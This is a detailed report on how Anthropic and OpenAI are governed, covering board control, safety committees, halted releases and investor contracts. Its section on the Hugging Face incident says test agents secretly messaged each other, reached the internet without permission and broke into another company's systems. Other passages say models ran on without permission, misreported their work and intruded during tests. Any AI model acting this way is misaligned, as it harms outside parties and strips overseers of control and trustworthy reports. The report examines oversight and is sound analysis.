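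The founders' share of the vote is much larger than their share of the stock. Financial Express reports that each has between 241 million and 246 million Class A shares, including some options and other rights, or about 1.7 billion in total. If the Public Benefit Fund's 846.8 million shares are 5% of Anthropic, the company has about 17 billion shares, so the seven founders together own roughly a tenth. They have pledged to give away 80% of that stock, which would leave them with about 2% of the company but still 50.1% of the vote. According to Lichtenberg, a founder can keep a say in the LLC even after giving away 98% of their shares.

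### Does the trust have a majority?

Anthropic promises on its cover page that the Class T directors will make up a majority of the board's "authorized" members, meaning all seats, including vacant ones. On a board of seven, that is at least four directors.

The Associated Press gives a more complicated count, which Head Topics repeats in *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a version edited partly by AI. In this account, the trust alone elects three directors, and three more are elected by the other stockholders, among whom the founders have the majority. The trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control.

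The two descriptions are compatible if the seventh seat is also a Class T seat. The cover says only that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove Class T directors, and the committee's consent could be one of the exceptions. This is an inference. The cover confirms that Class T directors hold a majority of the seats, but the consent requirement comes from the press account.

If that account is right, the trust fills three of the seven seats alone and shares control of the seventh with the founders. The founders can't put their own candidate in that seat, because the trust nominates, but they can probably block a candidate they dislike. If they rejected every nominee, the seat would presumably stay empty and the trust would have chosen three of the six directors in office, which is not a majority.

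A Reuters report on KSL adds that Daniela Amodei sits on the nominating committee. Nasdaq normally expects such a committee to consist of independent directors but exempts a "controlled company", which Anthropic is because the trust elects most of its board. The trust's majority has thus helped Amodei, a founder, join the committee that can apparently block one of the trust's choices.

The seventh seat would matter most if the trust wanted a new chief executive. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the prospectus gives the trust no direct power to dismiss Dario Amodei. The trustees would have to work through the board, where a dismissal would normally take four votes out of seven. If the trust's three directors wanted him to go and the three elected by other stockholders wanted him to stay, the seventh director would decide. If that director sided with Amodei, the trustees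 couldn't choose a replacement director without the nominating committee's consent. If the trust fully controlled four seats, it could elect four directors who favoured a change, though they would still owe their duties to the company and have to judge the matter for themselves.

Anthropic's investors may have wanted this protection. After the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, investors and customers asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen there. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reports that he told them it could not. A rule that both camps must accept the deciding director makes a sudden dismissal less likely, even a justified one. Stavros Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, told the Associated Press that the trust can hold Anthropic to account on issues such as safety only up to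 a point.

The trust still constrains the founders. They control enough general votes to elect the directors chosen that way, but those directors hold only three seats, according to the Associated Press. To get a fourth vote on the board, the founders must persuade the seventh director or someone the trust elected.

### After the founders leave

According to Lichtenberg, the Class F share goes away once the LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. Libnanews reports that Anthropic takes back the share, for no payment, only after a further 450 days. On that timetable, the founders' voting power could last for about a year and a half after most of them had left.

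Class A stockholders would then elect the directors that the trust does not choose, while the trust would keep its seats. Mowshowitz expects the founders to largely run Anthropic indefinitely, and the trust to run it once enough of them have gone. The trust might also find it easier to fill the seventh seat if no founder sat on the nominating committee.

Anthropic would still be hard to take over if it lost its founders. Reuters reported that once Class F has ended, the board will divide into three groups of similar size, with directors serving three-year terms. If stockholders elected one group each year, as is usual with such boards, a hostile buyer with every Class A share could need three annual elections to replace all the directors it was entitled to choose. Even then, the buyer would have only a minority of the board if the trust still held its Class T share. Large American companies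 have mostly abandoned staggered terms because these terms make directors less responsive to stockholders. That is part of the appeal for Anthropic, because it has long worried about powerful AI falling into the wrong hands.

All of this assumes that the trust survives, and a large enough majority of stockholders can change its powers without the trustees' agreement.

### OpenAI's nonprofit and its Class N stock

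OpenAI also has Class N stock, which gives the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation control over who sits on OpenAI PBC's board. Anthropic's Class N stock instead gives business partners a share of the profits without a vote.

Not For Private Gain (2026) says the Foundation has the "sole power to appoint" directors of OpenAI PBC and the "power to remove" them. No investor can elect a director, whatever its stake. On paper, this puts the Foundation in a stronger position than Anthropic's trust, which shares the election of the board with the founders.

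The word "sole" applies to appointing directors but not to removing them, so other stockholders might be able to remove a director they considered too cautious. Section 141(k) of Delaware's corporation law offers some protection against this. When a charter lets one class of stock elect a director, only that class can remove the director without cause. OpenAI's agreements don't make clear whether other stockholders have any further power of removal. Even if they do, only the Foundation could appoint the successor.

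OpenAI is reportedly planning to list on the stock market in 2027 or sooner. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to confirm that the Foundation will keep its Class N powers after the listing.

The Foundation also has a financial interest that Anthropic's trustees lack. It owns OpenAI PBC stock, which Not For Private Gain values at close to $200 billion, and will use its wealth for charity. If delaying a model reduced OpenAI's value by 10%, the Foundation would have about $20 billion less to give away. Its directors wouldn't lose that money themselves, but they could sincerely believe that a profitable release would do more good than a cautious delay.

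### Two boards with the same people

The Foundation's power to replace directors is useful only if its board is willing to judge them. As of September 2026, every member of the Foundation's board except Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, also sat on OpenAI PBC's board.

If OpenAI PBC's directors approved a release and the model then caused an accident, the Foundation's board would have to decide whether those directors should keep their seats. Everyone on the Foundation's board except Kolter would have voted on the release. They would be deciding whether to remove themselves or each other, and might find it awkward to conclude that approving the release was reckless.

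If the same people sit on both boards, they know what the company is doing without having to ask for reports, and they can't easily claim that nobody told them about a danger. A nonprofit board of complete outsiders might depend on executives for all its information, as Anthropic's trustees largely do. But people who sit on both boards are overseeing themselves, so they can't offer much independent oversight, however well informed they are.

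OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware are meant to reduce the problem. Directors who serve on both boards must attend yearly training on their duties to each. A majority of OpenAI PBC's directors must be independent, although the board itself decides whether an outside business relationship compromises a director's independence. Within a year of the October 2025 recapitalization, at least one person besides Kolter must serve only on the nonprofit's board.

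Not For Private Gain reported that OpenAI had not named that person by September 2026, ten months into the one-year deadline. OpenAI had appointed David Vélez and Robin Vince as new directors, but to both boards. Both run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers, which the group sees as a possible conflict of interest. OpenAI was not in breach when the group published its report, because the deadline had not passed. It is unconfirmed whether the company has since named a second director.

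A second nonprofit-only director would help a little. Kolter would have a colleague with no decisions at OpenAI PBC to defend, and the two could press for an inquiry or record their objections. They still could not outvote the directors who sit on both boards. The Foundation could judge the company independently only if most of its directors were outsiders, which the agreements do not require.

The nonprofit also lacks staff to oversee the company. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of staff dedicated to overseeing OpenAI PBC, and the Foundation had no chief executive of its own, though it had hired people for its charitable grants. Part-time directors without staff can dismiss a chief executive, but they would struggle to gather the evidence to justify it.

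### Founder control without a guardian

Most founder-controlled technology companies have no equivalent of Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's Foundation. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through stock with extra votes. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, went public in June 2026 with power concentrated in Elon Musk's hands, according to the Reuters report *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* in The Straits Times. Investors can't force either man to release a model early, but if he decides to do so, no independent body has board seats it could use to oppose him.

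Less is known publicly about private developers such as Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab. A private company doesn't have to publish a prospectus, and its founders and investors can divide the board seats in a confidential voting agreement. A founder there might have as much control as Zuckerberg or very little.

Extra votes for founders have become common. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with multiple classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This suggests that founder control does not usually ruin investors, at least at first. It doesn't show that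 the extra votes caused the better results, because founders of the most promising companies can most easily demand extra votes.

The main objection to founder control is that it protects managers along with the mission. A founder who can ignore an investor's demand for a reckless release can also ignore a complaint that the company is badly run. Anthropic's prospectus acknowledges part of this, warning that the structure could make it harder for stockholders to remove directors and that the founders' interests may differ from those of other stockholders, according to *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*, UA.News' summary of a CNBC report.

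Meta's history strengthens the objection, because some of its investors were asking for more safety. The Straits Times reports that Meta spent years resisting shareholder activists who tried to raise children's safety at its annual meetings. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about children's safety. If those shareholders had been able to win a vote, Meta might have acted sooner. Protecting a company from its investors therefore helps safety only when the people in control care more about safety than the investors do.

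Anthropic says its founders elect the board. In its prospectus, it calls them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and they have given some evidence for this by leaving OpenAI, where they all once worked, and pledging most of their stock to charity. Their power is also less concentrated than Musk's at SpaceX, since at least four people must agree. Once they have given away most of their shares, they will gain less from a profitable but dangerous release.

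This reply depends a lot on the seven people it describes. They are old colleagues, two of them are siblings, and they have stayed united since they founded the company, so they may rarely disagree when a decision needs four votes. Giving away their stock weakens their financial motive to take risks, but it also means they would lose less money if their decisions turned out badly, and stockholders still couldn't vote them out.

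Founder control is easier to defend at Anthropic than at Meta or SpaceX because the trust can fill at least three board seats with people the founders didn't choose. Those directors can question executives, demand evidence and vote against a release. They would probably need the seventh director's vote as well to stop a release over the founders' objections.

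## Who can stop a model release, and has anyone done so?

Replacing directors is a slow way to stop a dangerous release. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the nonprofit's board, can act faster by making the company hold a model back. Its chair has testified that it formally asked for delays twice. At Anthropic, trustees and a board committee oversee safety, but neither is confirmed to have stopped a release. Both companies paused expensive work in 2026, and OpenAI withheld a finished model. The known decision-makers in these cases were managers.

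### From advisers to overseers

OpenAI formed the SSC in May 2024 to advise the full board, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, was one of its members (OpenAI, 2024). That September it became an independent oversight committee chaired by Zico Kolter, according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). SD Times' *OpenAI announces changes to its safety and security practices* lists the other members as Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Altman was no longer a member. The committee had already reviewed the release of the o1 model, and it could delay later releases until OpenAI dealt with the committee's concerns.

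The committee therefore had this power a year before the October 2025 recapitalization. The attorneys general of California and Delaware made it part of their agreements with OpenAI, and the nonprofit must now notify California's attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority.

### What the committee can do

Paragraph 9 of the memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI places the SSC in the nonprofit, not in OpenAI PBC. It also requires the nonprofit and the PBC to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. An approval right is normally stronger than a right to object, because the company has to wait for an answer before it acts. The committee oversees "model development and deployment", so its authority should cover how OpenAI trains and tests models as well as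 whether it releases them.

Under paragraph 11, the SSC can require safeguards, and can halt a release even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains those thresholds and sets safeguards according to a model's capabilities in fields such as hacking and biology. Suppose a new model is too weak at hacking to reach a threshold, but testers notice that it lies to users about its work. The framework might permit the release, but the committee could still stop it. Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee deals with the entire range of safety and security issues, not only threats to humanity's existence (Fortune, 2025).

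The SSC's chair may not be a director of OpenAI PBC, but paragraph 10 lets the chair attend every meeting of its board and the board's committees. The chair also receives whatever the board regularly receives, plus anything else the board is given about safety and security. This is more than a venture investor's observer usually gets, since a company can often ask such an observer to leave the room. But paragraph 10 does not entitle the chair to hear about a problem that employees keep from the board.

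OpenAI has not published the documents that would show how these powers work in practice. These include the nonprofit board's written consent of September 15, 2024, which defines the committee's authority, and the contract containing the approval right. OpenAI had to give the contract to California's attorney general, but Not For Private Gain notes that the company has told the public nothing about it, not even whether it is still in force.

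Depending on the missing wording, the contract might require the committee's consent before every release, or only let it object to releases it hears about. It might also treat silence as consent after a few days. Because the right is in a contract rather than the charter, a stockholder could challenge it with the argument that succeeded in *Moelis*, the Delaware case about a stockholder's advance vetoes. OpenAI could reply that section 122(18) permits such contracts with stockholders, and that the nonprofit is a stockholder.

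The committee is also not fully separate from the company, although it is part of the nonprofit. Kolter was still its only member outside OpenAI PBC's board in early September 2026. If the SSC's membership had not changed since 2024, the other three were overseeing a company they also helped to run. D'Angelo has a business connection too, because Quora's chatbot platform, Poe, is a major OpenAI customer. The three must consider only the mission when they decide safety questions in either role, but they might still hesitate to block a release they had supported as company directors.

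### Two requests for delay

The best evidence that the SSC uses its power is Kolter's May 2026 testimony in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI. In the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes, Kolter recalled "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had also delayed models on many other occasions by asking for information or more data before its final review. He testified that nobody had pushed back.

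This is sworn evidence that a body investors do not appoint has delayed releases, but the public does not know which models the committee delayed, why, or for how long. The delays may have happened before the recapitalization. Kolter's description would fit either a three-day wait for a test result or a three-month delay that cost a billion dollars. The absence of pushback may mean that managers respect the committee, or that it has only requested delays they did not mind.

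The informal delays may matter more than the two formal ones. A manager who expects the committee to ask for test results has a reason to finish the tests before setting a release date, and may drop a model the committee would probably reject. Very few formal interventions could therefore mean either that the committee works well or that it approves everything.

### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a useful case for judging oversight because OpenAI later published much of the timeline. The models involved were being tested on their hacking skills and were working as agents, which carry out long tasks on their own.

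Most dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), but June 27 and July 7 come from Not For Private Gain.

| Date | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | Agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving each other messages | Apparently nobody at OpenAI |
| Late May | Agents used the message board and reached the internet without permission | An internal OpenAI team saw some of this |
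| June 27 | Responders linked suspicious activity to a test but advised that stopping it was unnecessary | The responders |
| July 4–5 | The agents' activity brought down an internal service, and the security team began repairs | The security team, but the leaders of the response did not know about the message board |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests | The staff running the tests |
| July 11–12 | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face detected the intrusion, but OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible |
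| July 16 | Hugging Face announced the attack | The public, though not who was behind it |
| July 19–20 | A security alert led OpenAI to its own agents | OpenAI's security staff |
| July 21 | OpenAI disclosed its role | The public and the SSC |

No public evidence shows that anyone told the SSC about the problem before July 21. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to explain what the committee knew about the earlier failures and whether it had any part in the decisions that led to the attack. The late May observations did not reach the leaders who handled the July 4 outage, so they probably did not reach a committee of outside directors either, but this is an inference. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. The company accepts that, with hindsight, it should have responded faster to some early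 signals.

The committee had some role after the attack, though the evidence comes from OpenAI itself. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its July 21 disclosure that it was regularly briefing the SSC on new controls that slowed its research. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) three days later that the committee was overseeing the company's review of the incident. OpenAI added on July 28 that it would discuss the completed review with the committee and with the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that assesses risks under the Preparedness Framework. The committee may have demanded changes in these meetings or only listened to presentations. OpenAI's August 26 summary describes the causes and remedies at length without mentioning the committee.

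The outside investigation does not fill this gap. OpenAI asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study the incident, but Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI limited them to the events of July 7 to 13. That period includes the agents' preparations and the attack, but not the late May observations, the June 27 advice, or the response to the July 4 outage, when OpenAI's staff had their best chances to warn the committee.

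The power to halt a release would not have prevented this attack, because the model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to sell, and it did the damage during testing. The SSC would have had to use its authority over model development, for example by forbidding further hacking tests until OpenAI understood how the agents were communicating. It could probably have done so if someone had told it in time.

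OpenAI has since made its rules clearer on when employees must report a concern, who can stop a run, and who can approve restarting it. Responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This lets the people most likely to notice a dangerous test stop it. But OpenAI's summary of the new rules does not mention any duty to inform the SSC, so employees could follow the rules without telling the committee.

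### Part-time overseers

Not For Private Gain doubts that the SSC could oversee OpenAI properly even if it received every warning. Its members are part-time directors with no known dedicated staff, and the workload could be enormous. In the Hugging Face incident alone, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Kolter, whose main job is at a university, and D'Angelo, who runs a company, can't read that much material themselves. They need someone to select what matters, and at present that person probably works for OpenAI.

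The California memorandum offers a partial remedy by requiring OpenAI PBC to supply the nonprofit, free of charge, with the employees and resources it reasonably needs. If they disagree about how much it needs, the nonprofit's board decides. The committee could therefore get help without depending on the company's goodwill, although borrowed employees might be reluctant to criticize the managers they would later return to. OpenAI has not published the agreement that governs this support.

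Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, gave the critics further reason to worry when he testified in *Musk v. Altman*. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he replied that OpenAI PBC does the research "and ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research, not giving a full account of how OpenAI oversees safety. Still, "grantmaking organization" is an odd description of a nonprofit whose committee is supposed to be able to overrule the company.

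OpenAI does not appear to have answered the staffing criticism directly. The closest it came was on September 9, 2026, when the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC. Christiano, a former Anthropic trustee, led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) from 2017 to 2021. He joined OpenAI PBC's board only as a non-voting observer, so he seems to be the second nonprofit-only director whom the attorneys general required by late October. If nobody else has joined or left, two of the committee's five members now have no vote on the company's board.

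Christiano is unlikely to be a complacent committee member. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) warned of a "meaningful risk" that fast progress in AI will lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon, and wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He also urged the world to judge developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify, a standard that is hard for the committee to meet because its decisions are mostly secret. His appointment adds expertise but not staff, and he has another job advising a US government centre that evaluates AI models, where he will recuse himself from model evaluations and anything involving OpenAI.

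The committee also depends on employees who are willing to report bad news. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, one of whom had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the SSC and two other oversight bodies, they argued that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly. They denied leaking to the press and wrote that they had dealt with outsiders only as their jobs required. The letter gives one side of the dispute, and OpenAI may have had good reasons that it has not made public. But even a justified dismissal can silence other employees if they do not understand which rule their colleagues broke. There is no known public reply from the committee.

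OpenAI may also have changed who prepares evidence for the SSC. According to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the work to other groups. That account is an AI-generated summary of press coverage, so it is weak evidence. If it is accurate, the SSC may find it harder to identify one team responsible for warning it.

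### Anthropic's trustees and safety committee

Anthropic's nearest equivalents to the SSC are the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, who reportedly receive advance notice of model launches, and its board's safety and risk committee.

Notice gives the trustees time to object, but the company does not have to wait for their approval. Suppose they learn on Monday that Anthropic will release a model on Friday, and they think the release is reckless. They can question executives and ask the directors to intervene. They could also threaten to replace the directors whom the trust elects, but finding suitable people in four days would be difficult, and the new directors would still have to decide for themselves whether to intervene. A few months' notice would make the threat more credible.

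The trustees also reportedly had some part in Anthropic's decision to limit the release of Claude Mythos, a powerful model, in 2026. Their involvement would be important evidence if they persuaded managers to give up a wider release, but much weaker evidence if they merely agreed after managers had already decided to restrict the model. It is unconfirmed which happened.

The two directors on the safety and risk committee are Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, according to the Reuters report on KSL. Narasimhan heads Novartis, so he has experience of an industry that must safety-test its products before selling them. Liddell is a former White House official. Reuters did not report whether the committee can halt a release or only advise the rest of the board.

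Even if it can, it differs from OpenAI's committee in two ways. It belongs to the company's own board, so there is no separate organization behind it. Its members also have the ordinary balancing duty of a public benefit corporation's directors, so they may count lost revenue as a reason to release a model, which OpenAI's committee members may not do. But a committee of company directors may get information more easily, and its members can raise a concern directly with the colleagues who will vote on it.

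### Who made the costly decisions of 2026?

A company's decision to delay a model shows that it was willing to be cautious. Managers at an ordinary company can also postpone a product, especially after an accident. For the delay to show that the separation from investors worked, someone outside management must have made the decision or stopped managers from reversing it.

In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had paused training for models it meant to release. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the pause lasted two weeks and that the company's largest planned training run remained on hold. OpenAI cited the Hugging Face attack and early signs that its next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. It restarted that run on August 28.

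Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, an OpenAI vice president, as telling reporters that work would stay on hold for as long as it took to meet the new requirements. OpenAI's managers may have had little choice about part of the pause, because the Preparedness Framework calls for development to stop when a model reaches a critical level. But Not For Private Gain found that the framework did not specify the safeguards that would let work on such a model resume, and accused OpenAI of improvising them. The lack of a written standard made this a good moment for independent review. The SSC was receiving briefings on the new controls, but it is unclear whether it approved the restart.

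**The September stop.** On September 20, an agent in a training run reached a public chatbot from an environment that was supposed to be offline. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models, and any other work in which those models used tools. This wider stop lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on OpenAI's later account.

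Nobody could expect part-time directors to meet within 15 minutes of an alert, so employees have to make the first decision in an emergency. But eleven days is long enough for directors to meet, examine the evidence and refuse to allow a restart if the new safeguards look weak. OpenAI has not made clear whether the SSC had to approve the restart.

OpenAI had planned to release **GPT-6.1 Astra** in October 2026 but decided in September not to. Mint reports that in tests the model sometimes carried on without asking for permission and failed to describe accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain also described a trade-off in which a model that keeps to its instructions may give up too easily when a task becomes difficult. The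 CBS News article does not mention the SSC.

This was the closest of OpenAI's 2026 decisions to the situation the committee exists for, because the company had a new product ready to sell and gave up the revenue. If the SSC had refused its approval, OpenAI would have had good evidence that its governance worked, and an obvious reason to publicize it. Instead, *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on November 18, presents both the training pauses and the withheld model as the company's own decisions. It adds that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review such decisions and the SSC "may" oversee them, which allows for cases in which neither does.

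**Anthropic's paused training environments.** In August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It had found that its models broke into other organizations' systems during tests. It is unconfirmed whether managers, the safety and risk committee or the whole board ordered the pause, or whether the trustees knew about it beforehand.

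| Decision | Who made it | Known role of an independent body |
|---|---|---|
| Two delays of unnamed OpenAI models | The SSC requested them | Direct, according to Kolter's testimony |
| Limited release of Claude Mythos | Unconfirmed | The trustees reportedly had a part |
| OpenAI's August training pause | OpenAI's managers, as far as is known | Briefings to the SSC on new controls |
| OpenAI's September stop | OpenAI's managers, as far as is known | None confirmed |
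| Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI's managers, as far as is known | None confirmed |
| Anthropic's paused training environments | Unconfirmed | None confirmed |

A more favourable reading of this record is that managers acted early because they expected the SSC to object, and that the rule making the mission the only consideration on safety made it easier for them to ignore the cost. But they also had ordinary reasons to be careful. OpenAI's agents had just attacked another company, regulators and customers were paying attention, and OpenAI was preparing to list on the stock market. A second attack could have cost its investors far more than a few weeks of lost training.

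Only Kolter's two requests clearly came from an independent body, and he testified that nobody resisted them. There is no public case in which managers wanted to release a model, an independent body refused, and the company obeyed.

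## What do contracts with the largest investors grant and withhold?

The largest outside investors in OpenAI and Anthropic also sell them computing power. Microsoft received about 27% of OpenAI PBC in the October 2025 recapitalization, and Amazon and Google together own about 28% of Anthropic. None of them can elect a director at the company it funds, and no published term lets them decide whether a model is safe to release. Their contracts give them revenue, technology, confidential information and, in some cases, the right to withhold money until the developer reaches a target. A developer that postponed a model could therefore miss a target and lose funding without any investor casting a vote.

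### What Microsoft gets from OpenAI

Microsoft invested its first $1 billion in 2019 and became OpenAI's exclusive supplier of computing power, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*, an Associated Press report. It also built OpenAI's technology into its own products. During OpenAI's leadership crisis in November 2023, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told an interviewer that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had "all of the rights to continue the innovation."

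The two companies have since amended their agreement several times, with the latest known amendment in April 2026. They have published summaries but not the contract itself. Microsoft (2026) and OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership* describe the April terms in the same words. Microsoft may use OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but its licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can now serve customers through any cloud company. Microsoft remains the primary cloud partner, and OpenAI's products will normally appear first on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

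Microsoft no longer shares revenue with OpenAI, but OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030. According to a press report, *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, that share is 20%, and the companies have not disclosed the new cap on total payments.

The revenue share gives Microsoft a direct interest in when models go on sale. If OpenAI held back a model for six months that would have earned $2 billion in that time, and the 20% applied to all of it, Microsoft would receive $400 million less. If OpenAI is on course to reach the cap before 2030, the delay would only postpone the payments, but otherwise Microsoft would never get the $400 million.

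### Who decides that OpenAI has reached AGI?

Under the early agreement, the partnership would also effectively end when OpenAI's nonprofit board decided that the company had built artificial general intelligence (AGI). This allowed investors to profit from ordinary models while letting the nonprofit withhold the most powerful technology from them.

The October 2025 agreement weakened this power. OpenAI could still declare that it had reached AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the claim. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified that claim or through 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to products would continue through 2032, even if OpenAI reached AGI before then.

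In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. Two months later, they announced that OpenAI's revenue payments would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The software developer Simon Willison compared the two statements and concluded that, "as far as I can tell", the AGI clause was dead (Willison, 2026). The research firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) interprets the amendment the same way. Both are outsiders' interpretations, and the sentence they rely on covers payments, so it doesn't settle whether the panel could still end Microsoft's access to research methods.

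The old clause was flawed because it gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a financial reason to dispute the declaration. The panel reduced this problem, and the April amendment removed it for the revenue payments. But the nonprofit also lost a contractual way to cut off its largest investor, and it is not known to have received anything similar in exchange.

### What Amazon and Google get from Anthropic

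Amazon and Google have fewer formal rights at Anthropic. Amazon has no votes, board seat or board observer, according to NDTV Profit's report on Anthropic's October filing. Court documents from 2025 showed the same for Google, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Google owns 14 percent of generative AI business Anthropic*.

Both companies invested largely through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for stock at a fixed price. Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026) gives conversion prices of about $2.09 or $5.05 per share, depending on the year. Ignoring interest, a $1 billion note at the lower price would convert into about 478 million shares, worth nearly $40 billion at the $83 per share that Anthropic charged in its public offering.

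Unlike ordinary lenders, the noteholders can't put much pressure on Anthropic by demanding repayment, because nobody would take $1 billion back in place of $40 billion in stock. But the notes do give them a large interest in Anthropic's share price. The notes also affect the company's reported results. Anthropic had a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* (2026), $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge, mainly for the rising value of the notes and similar instruments.

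Ownership limits prevent some of the notes from converting into stock. Google may own at most 14.99% of Anthropic. Amazon's limit is 12%, which Amazon chose not to waive, but an amended filing put its stake after the listing at 14.7%. The limit may use a different share count, though press accounts do not explain the difference. If Amazon converted all its notes, it would own 23.8%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*.

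In return, Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud services through April 2036 and pay any shortfall. It can cancel only if Amazon materially breaches the contract.

| | Microsoft at OpenAI | Amazon at Anthropic | Google at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stake | About 27% in October 2025 | 14.6% at the listing | 13.4% at the listing |
| Can elect directors? | No | No | No |
| Board seat or observer | Gave up its observer seat in 2024 | Neither | Neither, as of 2025 |
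| Main supply terms | OpenAI's products appear first on Azure | At least $110 billion of cloud spending | Five gigawatts of computing capacity, shared with Broadcom |
| Known conditions on future money | None | Computing capacity | Revenue |

### Money that depends on targets

The last row of the table matters most for safety. In April 2026 Google invested $10 billion in Anthropic and agreed to invest another $30 billion if the company met performance targets, according to Bloomberg's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026). Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026) reports that the contracts Anthropic filed in October let Google make the $30 billion depend on revenue.

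Google's condition resembles the request in the invented example to hold back $4 billion until the next model was on sale. That request was incompatible with independent safety decisions. Google's condition is probably milder, since revenue from older models could satisfy it. But if Anthropic withheld a new model long enough to miss a target, it could lose access to billions of dollars just when its income was falling short.

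How serious this risk is depends on numbers that Anthropic blacked out. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times what it was a year earlier, so it may have met some of the targets easily. Only $20 billion of Google's conditional money remained in October, which suggests Google had already provided the other $10 billion.

Amazon has agreed to provide up to $15 billion, in instalments of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. These milestones are less of a threat to a cautious company, because Anthropic could keep a model off the market and still use more of Amazon's chips, for instance to test it. A long pause in training would be harder to reconcile with the milestones, because the company might then need less capacity.

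Press reports differ on how much Amazon has already paid. NDTV Profit reports $13 billion, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) cites $18 billion from Amazon's quarterly report. The difference may be a first $5 billion instalment of a $20 billion commitment, paid between the two counts, which would leave $15 billion unpaid.

### What the competition authorities found

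The best independent evidence about these contracts is a January 2025 staff report from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American competition and consumer protection agency, which can order companies to hand over documents. The report covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The staff read contracts and internal papers that outsiders have never seen. But they often wrote that "at least one" partnership contained a term and blacked out the details, so readers usually can't tell which company had it. The terms may also have changed since.

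The staff found that the cloud companies had some rights to influence the developers, but none that let them run the developers. At least one partnership let the cloud company's senior executives consult with or advise the developer, and at least one entitled the cloud company to advance notice of important decisions. The cloud companies varied in how much they used these rights.

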